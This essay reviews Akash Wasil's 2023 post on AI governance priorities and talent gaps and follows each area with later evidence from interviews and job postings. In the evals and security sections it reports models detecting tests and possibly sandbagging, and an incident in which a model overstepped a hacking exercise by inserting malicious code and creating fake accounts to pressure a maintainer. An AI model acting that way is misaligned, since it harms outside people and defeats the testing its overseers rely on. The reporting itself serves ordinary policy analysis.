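# Akash Wasil's 2023 Post on Priorities and Talent Gaps in AI Governance

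## What the post is and how it was made

*AI Governance & Strategy: Priorities, talent gaps, & opportunities* is a post of a little over a thousand words about research and careers in AI governance. Akash Wasil, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology who had moved into AI safety, published it on 3 March 2023 on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Wasil names five areas of work that governance professionals kept raising with him: tests of AI models for dangerous behaviour, regulation through computing power, security at AI companies, policies on publishing research and sharing models, and communication about the risk of human extinction. He also notes what kinds of people each area seemed to lack.

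Wasil wrote the post to summarize what he had learned from conversations in which people regularly asked three questions. The first was which areas of AI governance were most important or most neglected. The second was how projects in those areas would lead to a safer outcome, step by step (their "theory of change"), and where those steps might fail. The third was which skills were missing and where the openings were.

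LessWrong started as a site for essays on human reasoning and became one of the main places where people worried about advanced AI publish their thinking. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. Neither site has peer review, but members can vote and comment on each other's posts. A post there is closer to a memo shared among colleagues than to a journal article, and Wasil wrote for readers who already took the danger from AI seriously and knew the vocabulary.

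AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and company policies that shape how AI is built and used, and the work of designing them. AISafety.info's *AI governance* divides that work into research on policy questions and efforts to inform and influence decision-makers in companies, nonprofits and national governments. (The site is an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, Rob Miles started it.) *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, describes a narrower community concerned with the most capable systems. Its members analyse the problems, map the options for dealing with them and make concrete proposals. Wasil's post belongs to that community. The case for the community's work is that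 technical fixes may not be enough. The career review *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* encourages people to go into technical safety research, but adds that government policy and corporate governance may also be necessary for AI to be broadly beneficial.

A talent gap is a kind of skill or experience that a field needs and has too little of. A gap can exist without a vacancy, as when a field badly needs hardware engineers but no organisation has the money or the managers to hire one. It can also exist when every job has hundreds of applicants, if none of them can draft a regulation. Field-building is the work of bringing people into a field, training them and placing them in jobs. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) reports on talks with people who were hiring and addresses field-builders directly. *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026), by the career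 advice group 80,000 Hours, contributes to field-building by listing courses, fellowships and organisations. Wasil's post is also a piece of field-building, and he wanted readers to act on it.

### Wasil and the posts of early 2023

At the University of Pennsylvania, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, Wasil studied how technology could promote mental health and how machine learning might improve care. TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices, says in its biography *Akash Wasil* that he shifted to technology policy and national security after learning about trends in frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. He has since worked for the Center for AI Safety, the Center for AI Policy and Control AI. Lawfare's *Akash Wasil* lists him as a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian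 think tank. In 2025 he joined the staff of the US House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where he worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

In early 2023, before his government work, Wasil was a relative newcomer who talked to many people and wrote up what he learned. In one earlier post, under his forum name, Akash, he described four questions he asked nearly every AI safety researcher he met, including what qualities besides general intelligence they looked for in promising researchers. He used the questions to develop an "inside view", which in these circles means a person's own working model of a problem rather than deference to other people's conclusions. On 31 January 2023, in *Talk to me about your summer/career plans*, he invited strangers to message him for help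 finding work in AI safety, and warned them that he was not a professional career adviser and that some of his advice would be wrong. In the March post, he again relied on one-to-one conversations and offered to make introductions.

Three days after that invitation came *Many AI governance proposals have a tradeoff between usefulness and feasibility*, which Wasil wrote with a co-author. They define a proposal's feasibility as the likelihood that someone implements it, and its usefulness as the reduction in existential risk to expect if someone does. Put together, the definitions give a simple product:

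expected benefit = (chance of adoption) × (risk removed if adopted)

A proposal that will probably fail can still be the better one to work on. To use invented numbers, a mild standard with an 80% chance of adoption that would cut the risk by one percentage point has an expected reduction of 0.8 points, while a harsh standard with a 10% chance that would cut it by ten points has an expected reduction of one point. Wasil's example compares quarterly audits by an outside body that can stop large training runs with internal audits that each AI company designs. Internal audits are easier to get but do less. They may also do harm, since a company that has just accepted a weak standard has less reason to accept a strong one. Wasil thinks cybersecurity might avoid this tradeoff, because even a purely selfish company would want to protect its secrets.

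One reader objected that the argument fits voluntary standards better than laws, since legislators have less reason to care how hard a rule is to follow. Another answered that laws involve the same tradeoff, since they bind everyone but are harder to pass. I think the second reader is more convincing, though neither comment addresses the authors' most practical claim, that too much effort was going into easy, weak standards. They called that claim speculative and acknowledged that they might have seen an unrepresentative set of proposals, which is also a concern with the March list.

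Wasil had also been interviewing mentors at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research (making AI systems do what their developers intend) with established researchers. He asked seven current or former mentors which participants had stood out and what the others lacked. They valued technical knowledge and concrete ideas about AI safety, but they also mentioned perseverance, resourcefulness and a willingness to ask for help more often than he had expected. Given his training in clinical psychology, he wondered whether he was "fishing" for such answers, but noted that they came up even when his questions were very open. Unlike that write-up, the March post doesn't include the number of interviewees, a list of questions or a remark on the interviewer's possible influence.

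### From conversations to a list

Wasil based the post on one-to-one conversations, held over a few weeks, with several people he describes as AI governance professionals. He picked out topics that came up frequently, which he calls "priority areas". He deliberately left some out and let his own view of what was valuable influence the rest. For each remaining area, he wrote a few sentences of summary, noted the missing skills and linked to further reading. Lennart Heim and Jeffrey Ladish commented on sections of the draft. Wasil does not say which sections, but the most likely are compute governance, where he links to Heim's work, and security, where he links to a post by both men.

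Wasil says that his method is not rigorous and his list is not comprehensive. He also says that he excluded some topics intentionally, that the list probably gives too much weight to what he himself rates highly, and that priorities will change as the field does.

Wasil mentions among several caveats that he deliberately left some topics out, but these exclusions matter more than that placement suggests. He doesn't name the topics or give his reasons, so readers can't infer anything from a topic's absence. It may never have come up, or everyone may have raised it and Wasil thought it unwise to publicize.

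It is harder to judge how far the post tilts towards Wasil's own views, but a later exchange hints at the direction. Later in 2023, another forum member argued that AI governance lacked good concrete proposals rather than public support. Wasil replied that the field needed both, but that he was more excited about raising awareness and winning political support, partly because a few governance professionals he trusted had told him this was the higher priority. His March post includes communication about extinction risk among its five areas but does not list drafting policy proposals as a separate area. That could reflect what his contacts said, what he believed, or his choice of contacts who shared his beliefs, and the published text doesn't show which.

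Readers also can't tell how widely any opinion was held. "Frequently" might mean nine people out of ten or three out of eight. Wasil doesn't name the interviewees or describe their employers, so readers can't check whether they came from AI companies, think tanks, government or one circle of friends. Even a high count would need to be read with care, because people in a small field read the same posts and talk to one another, and five who name the same shortage may be repeating a single judgement. Wasil singles out only one speaker, an unnamed security professional who asked him to send along anyone interested in both reducing existential risk and learning security.

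He also does not rank the five areas, although his first question was about importance and neglect. He calls security very neglected but says nothing comparable about the others. He doesn't say how large the talent gaps are either. For example, he says that people who build tests for AI models need engineers, but not how many they need or whether this need is greater than the need for policy experts.

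The method can support a modest claim, that in the weeks before March 2023 some people working in AI governance were saying the field needed certain skills. That was useful at the time, because ChatGPT was three months old, outsiders had little information, and a proper survey would have taken months to design and run. Conversations also reveal needs that employers have not yet advertised as jobs. A quick, partial report may be good enough for a student deciding what to read next or whom to write to, but it is weak evidence for deciding how many people a training programme should admit or which of two careers will do more good.

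### The question that got little answer

Wasil devotes very little of the post to the theory of change behind each area or how it might fail. He sketches one mechanism under model evaluations, or evals, which test whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Companies might agree that if a test for deception comes back positive, everyone stops building larger models until certain evidence of safety arrives. For the other areas, he mostly asks what the work could achieve. He warns in general terms that each area has downside risks and that well-meaning people can easily do harm.

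The March post leaves out the argument for evals but links to a post that Wasil had published on 7 February, *How evals might or might not prevent catastrophic risks from AI*, which contains it. There he imagines a future in which evals avert a catastrophe in 2027. Researchers develop tests during 2023. In 2024 the leading companies sign a common agreement and accept an outside board to run it. Governments begin to monitor large training runs in 2025, and by 2026 models are capable enough to set off tests for deception and power-seeking. In 2027 a model sets off one of these tests partway through a training run, the company pauses, and researchers from several organisations use the time to make the system safe.

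Then he looks for the weak points and puts a rough probability on each:

| Way the plan could fail | Wasil's guess |
|---|---|
| Nobody develops useful evals | 25% |
| Companies refuse to adopt them | 10% |
| A weaker set of standards crowds them out | 10% |
| Developers learn to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem | 18% |
| Work on evals speeds up dangerous capabilities | 2% |
| A model fails a test and the company presses on regardless | 20% |

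He treats each figure as conditional on the earlier steps having worked. Multiplying the chances of getting past each of the six steps (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.98 × 0.80) gives about a 39% chance that the whole plan works. Wasil calls the figures wild guesses and the breakdown too simple, and he had no private information about what the companies were doing, so the 39% should carry no weight as a forecast. The exercise is still useful because it shows where a plan depends on engineering and where it depends on persuading executives, which are different talent gaps. The March post has no such breakdown for the other four areas, so it gives little reasoning to examine for a reader who doubts that, say, more security staff would lower the risk of extinction.

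### Reception

Wasil had asked readers to add their own ideas in the comments, which might have filled some of the gaps in his list. The only commenter on LessWrong was a college senior who wanted to talk about summer plans and meet professionals in the field. A copy of the EA Forum page stored in September 2025 shows no comments. Nobody publicly disputed any of his five areas or proposed a sixth. More people may have responded privately, because Wasil had also asked readers to message him, and he had been impressed by how many good people wrote after a similar invitation in May 2022. It is unknown how many did so this time.

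At least one guide for beginners, AISafety.info's *How can I work on AI policy?*, includes the post in a short reading list, alongside a career review, a governance course and an overview of the field. The post appears in a development copy of the guide stored in October 2024 and in a copy from December 2025, more than two and a half years after publication. The editors offer the list as a stopgap while they work on a fuller answer. In one line, they describe the post as covering skills and backgrounds "in high demand", but they omit Wasil's warnings about how he arrived at them.

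## The five areas and the skills each was said to lack

The table condenses the problem and the missing skills that Wasil describes for each area.

| Area | Problem | Skills said to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Dangerous models are hard to recognise | Engineering; a strong grasp of alignment and language models; experience with agreements among many parties |
| Compute governance | Rules on AI might work through computing power, but someone has to design them | Technical knowledge, especially of hardware; experience with regulation and complex systems |
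| Security | AI companies hold secrets worth stealing, and AI may learn to hack | Security professionals; generalists willing to retrain |
| Publication and model-sharing policies | Sharing research and models has both benefits and risks | A background in biology, cybersecurity or nuclear technology; generalist research |
| Communicating about existential risk | Many proposals need decision-makers who understand the danger | Writing and speaking; policy experience; judgement about which ideas to spread |

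### Model evaluations

For background on evals, Wasil links to a post by Beth Barnes, who was then building evals at the Alignment Research Center, and to a paper by Ethan Perez, whose group had used language models to write large sets of test questions for other models.

Wasil gives the example of an agreement to stop scaling (training ever larger models) if an eval for deception comes back positive, and not to resume until some specified evidence, Y, arrives. Such an agreement needs all three of the skills he lists.

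Engineers have to build the test. They might put a model to work as an assistant in a mock company, where it can hide a mistake from its supervisor, repeat the scenario hundreds of times, and compare what the model told the supervisor with what it did. A bug in this setup can look like deception, and false alarms are expensive when they stop an industry. As an invented example, suppose five companies each run the test four times a year on honest models, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one needless halt in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The engineers could require stronger signs of deception, but then more deceptive models would pass.

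People who understand alignment have to decide what the test should look for. A model that states a falsehood may have misread a document, repeated an error from its training data or misled its supervisor on purpose, and only the last is deception. They also have to define Y, which is harder. A company could retrain the model until it passes, but the model may then have learned only to pass that test. It would be more convincing if researchers found the cause of the deception, removed it, and then saw honest behaviour in tests that were not used in training.

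The third group has to persuade companies to sign. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so each will want to know that the others will stop too. Negotiators have to settle who runs the test, who sees the results and what counts as scaling. They also need to know what each party fears, such as outside testers leaking trade secrets. They will struggle to persuade companies to accept a system that causes an accidental halt in two years out of three. The engineers can't reduce that rate until someone has defined what counts as an error.

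OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by his counterpart at Anthropic (Kaplan, 2026), describes the proposal, in which each company would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, together with other measurements. Loss is easier to measure than deception, but a limit on loss alone would miss abilities that a model gains in the later stage of training, when it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

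Evals for deception have run into a problem that Wasil doesn't mention in the March post. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses its title term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may deliberately underperform when tested for dangerous skills, or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

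Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A deception eval could therefore flag a model because it had misunderstood the test. To rule that out, testers need to know how the model interprets the test's purpose, which is a job for the people with strong models of alignment in Wasil's list.

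The terms on which outsiders test a company's models are also still under negotiation. For METR, an independent evaluator, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Barnes wrote the post on evals that Wasil had linked to. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but such an arrangement would hardly be enough to support an agreement to halt an industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

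### Compute governance

Wasil starts from the premise that AI progress has come largely from more compute, the field's word for computing power. If so, governments have a way to influence that progress, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make and are therefore easier to control than ideas for better algorithms, which can be sent by email. For further reading, he points to a series of posts and a reading list by Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute, and to a post by a forum member named Mauricio.

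A rule on compute involves three jobs. Someone has to set a standard, such as requiring a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOP). Inspectors have to verify that companies comply by finding out how many chips each company has and what it did with them. Someone also has to enforce the rule, perhaps with fines or by cutting off a violator's supply of chips. Hardware specialists know what a given chip can do and whether its owner could fake the records. People with regulatory experience are better placed to foresee that a company might split one large training run into several small ones or move it abroad.

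An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 3 × 10²¹ over 90 days. To reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, a company needs about 32,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they draw around 45 megawatts, enough for a good-sized town, so the inspectors would be looking for a site of roughly that size. A training run a tenth as large needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply without attracting notice.

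Wasil went on to work on verification himself. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, looked for ways to catch a country that trains an unauthorised model or runs an unauthorised data centre. They found ten and sorted them by whose cooperation each requires:

- Five need none from the suspected country: satellite and heat imaging, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records, and financial intelligence.
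- Three need the country to admit inspectors, to its data centres, its chip factories or its AI developers.
- Two need special hardware, in the form of chips that report their location or report unauthorised use.

They give precedents for the methods that need no cooperation, and describe ways to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what countries tell it about their nuclear activities, but a country could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake. Energy readings can give an estimate of the number of operations, though perhaps only one accurate enough to expose large violations. They suggest combining several imperfect methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. They drew on existing literature and informal interviews with experts, and, as in the March 2023 post, they say that the list isn't systematic. They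 leave how to punish a violator to later work.

By late 2026 some researchers wanted to verify what companies use their chips for as well as how many they have. To check a slowdown in AI development, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log all its computing, record what each job was for, and publish the totals. In their illustration, research on making models more capable uses 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They argue that the basic version would fail if companies had a strong motive to cheat, and that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would need the mix of skills that Wasil described, because they would have to understand both the logs and the incentive to falsify them.

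The premise behind this area looks weaker than it did in 2023. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a licensing rule with that threshold would have missed them. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to produce dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that since the claim covers only "most" of the models, Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

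Nesov's reading is compatible with what Anthropic disclosed, but it only reduces the problem, since a threshold that covers only a company's strongest model doesn't cover much. Kaplan also says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, and companies need a lot of it to find better algorithms. That favours rules on a company's total computing, as Dean and Larsen propose, over a limit on any single training run.

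Governments still try to govern AI by controlling access to chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers companies that rent American chips in another country's data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up a large site.

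The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, says the rule should stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS (2026) gives national security as the reason and does not mention extinction. Still, setting the threshold and writing the clause on linked data centres required the knowledge of hardware and evasion that Wasil's contacts said was scarce.

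### Security

In his summary of this area, Wasil does not separate three dangers that need different defences. The first is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief gets the model without paying to develop it and can remove its safeguards. Developers can protect weights as they would other secrets, for example by strictly limiting which employees can reach the files. The second danger is that AI may help human hackers, whose targets could be hospitals or power companies with no connection to AI. A developer can train its model to refuse such requests and can monitor for misuse, but the potential victims have to fix their own systems. The third is that an AI system may hack on its own initiative. Its developer then has to contain a program running on the developer's own machines, often with permissions the developer granted.

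Beyond these defences, Wasil thought security professionals could spread a "security mindset" through AI companies and improve other decisions. He links to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that contrasts this mindset with ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid engineer blocks every attack that comes to mind, while an engineer with a security mindset tries to make the system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. This habit is useful for anyone judging a claim that a new model is safe. Wasil also links to a post by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim on information security and AI, one by a forum member called elspood, and a passage on security careers by Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker and writer on AI risk.

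The other group he lists is generalists who would retrain. The evidence for this gap is thin, since it comes mainly from the one unnamed security professional who asked for referrals. The gap is still plausible, because experienced security staff have many well-paid alternatives and few knew or cared about existential risk in 2023. It may have been easier to teach security to people who already cared. But a newcomer needs years of practice before anyone should rely on them to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

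In 2023, Wasil wrote that AI systems might become capable of autonomous hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that models had acted against real people during its own cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise in a simulated network, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected outside people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model tried to insert malicious code into a piece of software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not an escape, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

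Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting in December 2026.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. It explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. Wasil had listed evals and security as separate areas, each with its own skill gap. Those gaps overlap more than his list implies, because a team that tests a model for hacking ability now needs people who can keep the model inside the test environment.

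### Publication and model-sharing policies

AI companies have to decide whether to publish their findings and how widely to share their models. The works that Wasil links to explain why neither full openness nor full secrecy is obviously right. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same for AI. If someone publishes a method for producing convincing fake text, no patch can protect the people who read it. Whether publication helps attackers more also depends on whether they would have found the method anyway and whether they have the skill to use it.

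The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Wasil also cites, has studied how openness affects competition among AI developers. Sharing spreads the benefits of AI faster in the short run. It also keeps rivals close together, so a developer with a narrow lead risks being overtaken if it slows down for safety. Openness about safety methods is easier to defend, because it lets everyone take precautions.

Shevlane's later work on "structured access" describes a middle course. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled interface, where it can limit what they do and cut off anyone who misuses it. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and nobody can recall the copies. The drawback of structured access is that outsiders learn less about how the model works and need the developer's permission to study it.

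Wasil asks for people from biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology because those fields have faced such choices for longer. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two groups of researchers to leave details out of papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The board later changed its position, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A biologist who remembers that dispute knows how hard it is to hold back a result once other scientists have heard of it. Wasil's second group, generalist researchers, would gather lessons from several fields, since no one field matches AI closely, and weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

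AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity tasks and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company that keeps a model with dangerous hacking skills behind an interface may therefore give defenders only about half a year before anyone can download something similar. Defenders can fix many known flaws in that time, but a company acting alone can't keep such skills restricted permanently.

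The US government has meanwhile given up one legal means of restricting the spread of models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 chip rule also removed the export-control category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created that category in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it would not enforce.

### Communicating about existential risk

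The last area supports the others, because several governance proposals will not be adopted unless policymakers and industry leaders understand the danger. Wasil asks for people who can write, make podcasts and explain ideas to different audiences without distorting them. He also wants people who have explained technical subjects to policymakers. A legislator's adviser may have ten minutes to meet and will want to know what the legislator should do, which essays about extinction rarely cover.

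The third skill is judgement about which ideas are worth spreading. Wasil says that people can misinterpret ideas about AI safety in many ways. A minister who hears that advanced AI could overpower humanity may conclude that the technology is dangerous, or that their country should build it first. A skilled writer who understands the risks poorly could make the second conclusion more common. For this area, Wasil links only to a post by Karnofsky.

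Legislators have since taken up the subject. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in the US Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Legislators could also see for themselves how much more capable AI had become, so it would be wrong to credit this attention to the people Wasil hoped to recruit.

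*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, also includes catastrophic and existential risks among five broad areas of risk from advanced AI. Its contributors consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing, and say that researchers don't yet understand well enough what could set off a catastrophe. They also used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries are. Most were relatively strong in institutions and organisation, and weaker in technical safety and evaluation and in verifying that companies comply. A government that accepts the warning about catastrophic risks may therefore still lack the staff to test a model or check a data centre.

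## What later interviews, surveys and job postings show

### Policy development

In June 2023, three months after Wasil's post, Sam Clarke held semi-structured interviews with people who were hiring for AI governance at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. Clarke says only that the number of interviewees was small, so the sample is hardly easier to judge than Wasil's. But the interviewees hired staff themselves, and Clarke reports separately what each type of employer wanted.

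All of them were interested in people for policy development, the work of turning a general aim into a concrete proposal that a government or company could adopt. For example, if the general aim is "AI companies should test their models", a policy developer has to specify which models and tests, who sees the results, and which agency has the legal power to demand them. Clarke attributes the shortage partly to how few people can both judge whether a policy would do more good than harm overall and work out what particular officials or managers would have to do to carry it out. Demand had also risen because chances to get a useful policy adopted were coming up more often.

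Wasil's list has no such area, partly because Wasil sorts the field mostly by topic and Clarke sorts it by type of work. Some of Wasil's gaps, such as experience with regulation for compute governance, are close to policy development. But sorting doesn't fully explain the difference, because Wasil gave communication about existential risk its own area, and that is also a type of work. Timing may matter too, since OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after Wasil published, and Clarke's interviewees were describing opportunities that had only begun to appear.

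The employers wanted policy developers for different jobs. Think tanks needed someone who could write a memo for decision-makers at short notice, before a political opportunity closed. AI companies wanted some people to work out what the company should do and others to build support for it among colleagues. Among the research organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wanted researchers who could run their own programme of work with little supervision. Rethink Priorities hoped to hire people to work on compute governance, the governance of AI companies, US rules that affect leading companies, and China, which Wasil's post does not mention.

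Some interviewees also told Clarke that junior researchers knew too few facts about how governments make policy, how developers train AI systems, or how the US had regulated cybersecurity. Many had instead focused on learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is useful but easy to pick up. Clarke calls these remarks anecdotal.

### Technical people who understand government

Clarke talked to only two people about technical work. They named evals, information security, forecasting and questions about AI hardware, which covers Wasil's first three areas. They had particular trouble finding researchers for questions that nobody had yet made precise. Clarke's example is "how good will decentralised AI training get?", meaning training spread over many separate sites. The answer matters for compute governance because small sites are harder for inspectors to spot. A contract engineer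 could measure how much a slow connection between two sites delays training. But someone first has to decide what "good" means, for instance whether a country could train a dangerous model this way within a year at a price it would pay. That takes engineering knowledge and a sense of what regulators need to know.

In December 2023 Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023). It describes twelve hypothetical people he wanted to see apply to a programme that pays for study and career changes. He based the list partly on conversations with many AI governance experts. Hazell warns that it covers only a few of the people he would be excited to fund, so a profile's absence is weak evidence that he wouldn't fund such a person.

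| Profile | Nearest gap in Wasil's post |
|---|---|
| Hardware engineer from a chip or cloud company | Hardware knowledge for compute governance |
| Machine-learning researcher moving into evals or similar work | Engineers and alignment experts for evals |
| Security specialist from a large technology company | Security professionals |
| Writer suited to journalism | Communicators |
| Policy professional with a record of success in Washington | Policy experience, but only for communication |
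| National security expert with experience of treaties | Experience with agreements among many parties |
| Biologist with experience of biosecurity policy | Biologists, but for publication policy |
| Lawyer in technology, competition or liability law | None |
| Economist who studies growth | None |
| Manager with ten or more years' experience, moving into policy | None |
| Academic who could found a research institute | None |
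| Expert in setting technical standards | None named, though Wasil mentions standards for monitoring compute |

Hazell's technical profiles match Wasil's most closely, but they require more experience. Hazell's security specialist has already played a key role in protecting a major company's systems, whereas Wasil also invited generalists who had yet to learn the subject.

Technical skills still seem to be scarce in governance. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review, says that the field badly lacks people with quantitative backgrounds, and it stresses the same three areas: compute, evals and security standards. Its opening example shows how a policy can fail without such people. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of chips above a certain performance. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same design but one specification reduced just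 enough to fall below the line. Somebody drafting such a rule has to know which specifications a designer can lower without making the chip much worse at training AI. The obstacle was technical knowledge rather than political support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another gap, remote access to restricted chips through the cloud.

Other evidence suggests that technical skill alone doesn't fill the gap. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. MATS Research runs the training programme whose mentors Wasil interviewed when it was called SERI MATS. Only a few of Teichman's interviews concerned governance, and in those the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies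 exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of what they lacked, such as a sense of political timing, is hard to learn from reading.

Wasil imagined more of a division of labour. Under compute governance, he asked for technical people to "support" governance professionals and listed experience with regulation as a separate gap. That can work if the two groups understand each other, but several experts told 80,000 Hours that people who can connect their discussions are especially useful. A team with a chip designer and a former congressional aide may still lack anyone who notices that the two mean different things by "performance".

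### What job postings measure

The largest body of data comes from job advertisements. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed on its job board between 13 March 2023, ten days after Wasil's post, and 9 March 2026. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills it requires, and Zurek counted the tags and their combinations. Research was the most common tag, at 43% of postings, followed by policy at 24.4%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many postings have two or three tags.

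| Skill that Wasil or Clarke described | Nearest tag | Postings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering for evals | Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Hardware expertise for compute governance | None | – | – |
| Security | Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Research on publication policy | None | – | – |
| Communication | Outreach | 253 | 6.9% |
| Policy development | Research and policy together | 414 | 11.3% |

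The tags only loosely match what Wasil described. Software engineers do much besides evals, and a job with both research and policy tags may involve studying policy without proposing any. An expert on AI chips might take a job with a research tag, a policy tag or neither. The tags therefore can't confirm or refute what Wasil wrote about compute governance and publication policy.

The job postings are more informative about security. Zurek grouped together 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and 314 of them (48.7%) had the security tag. Subtracting these from the totals of 3,654 postings and 683 security jobs leaves 3,009 postings from other employers, of which 369 (12.3%) had the tag. The share at the AI companies was therefore about four times as high. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645 jobs, but it doesn't explain the difference, because its own share was 45.5%,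 slightly below the group's.

This supports Wasil's view that AI companies needed security professionals. It is less informative about the people he most wanted to recruit, who would come to security because they cared about existential risk. Any company with valuable secrets and a fast-growing staff will advertise for security engineers, and the tag doesn't show whether the employer cares what motivates them.

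The need for engineers to work on evals also gets some support from the 215 postings by the British government's AISI, a third of which had the software engineering tag. The share was 11.7% among the 171 postings from other public institutions, which mostly wanted people for policy. Outreach jobs were concentrated at nongovernmental organisations, which used the outreach tag in 92 of 440 postings (21%), compared with 5% for all other employers. A communicator who took Wasil's advice in 2023 would have found few openings at AI companies or in government.

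A shortage depends on both supply and demand, and a count of job postings measures only demand. Employers might advertise 100 jobs for software engineers and 100 for chip verification specialists, then receive applications from 500 qualified engineers but only 20 qualified specialists. Only the specialists would be scarce, even though both groups had the same number of postings. Zurek's data don't include applications or how long each job stayed open.

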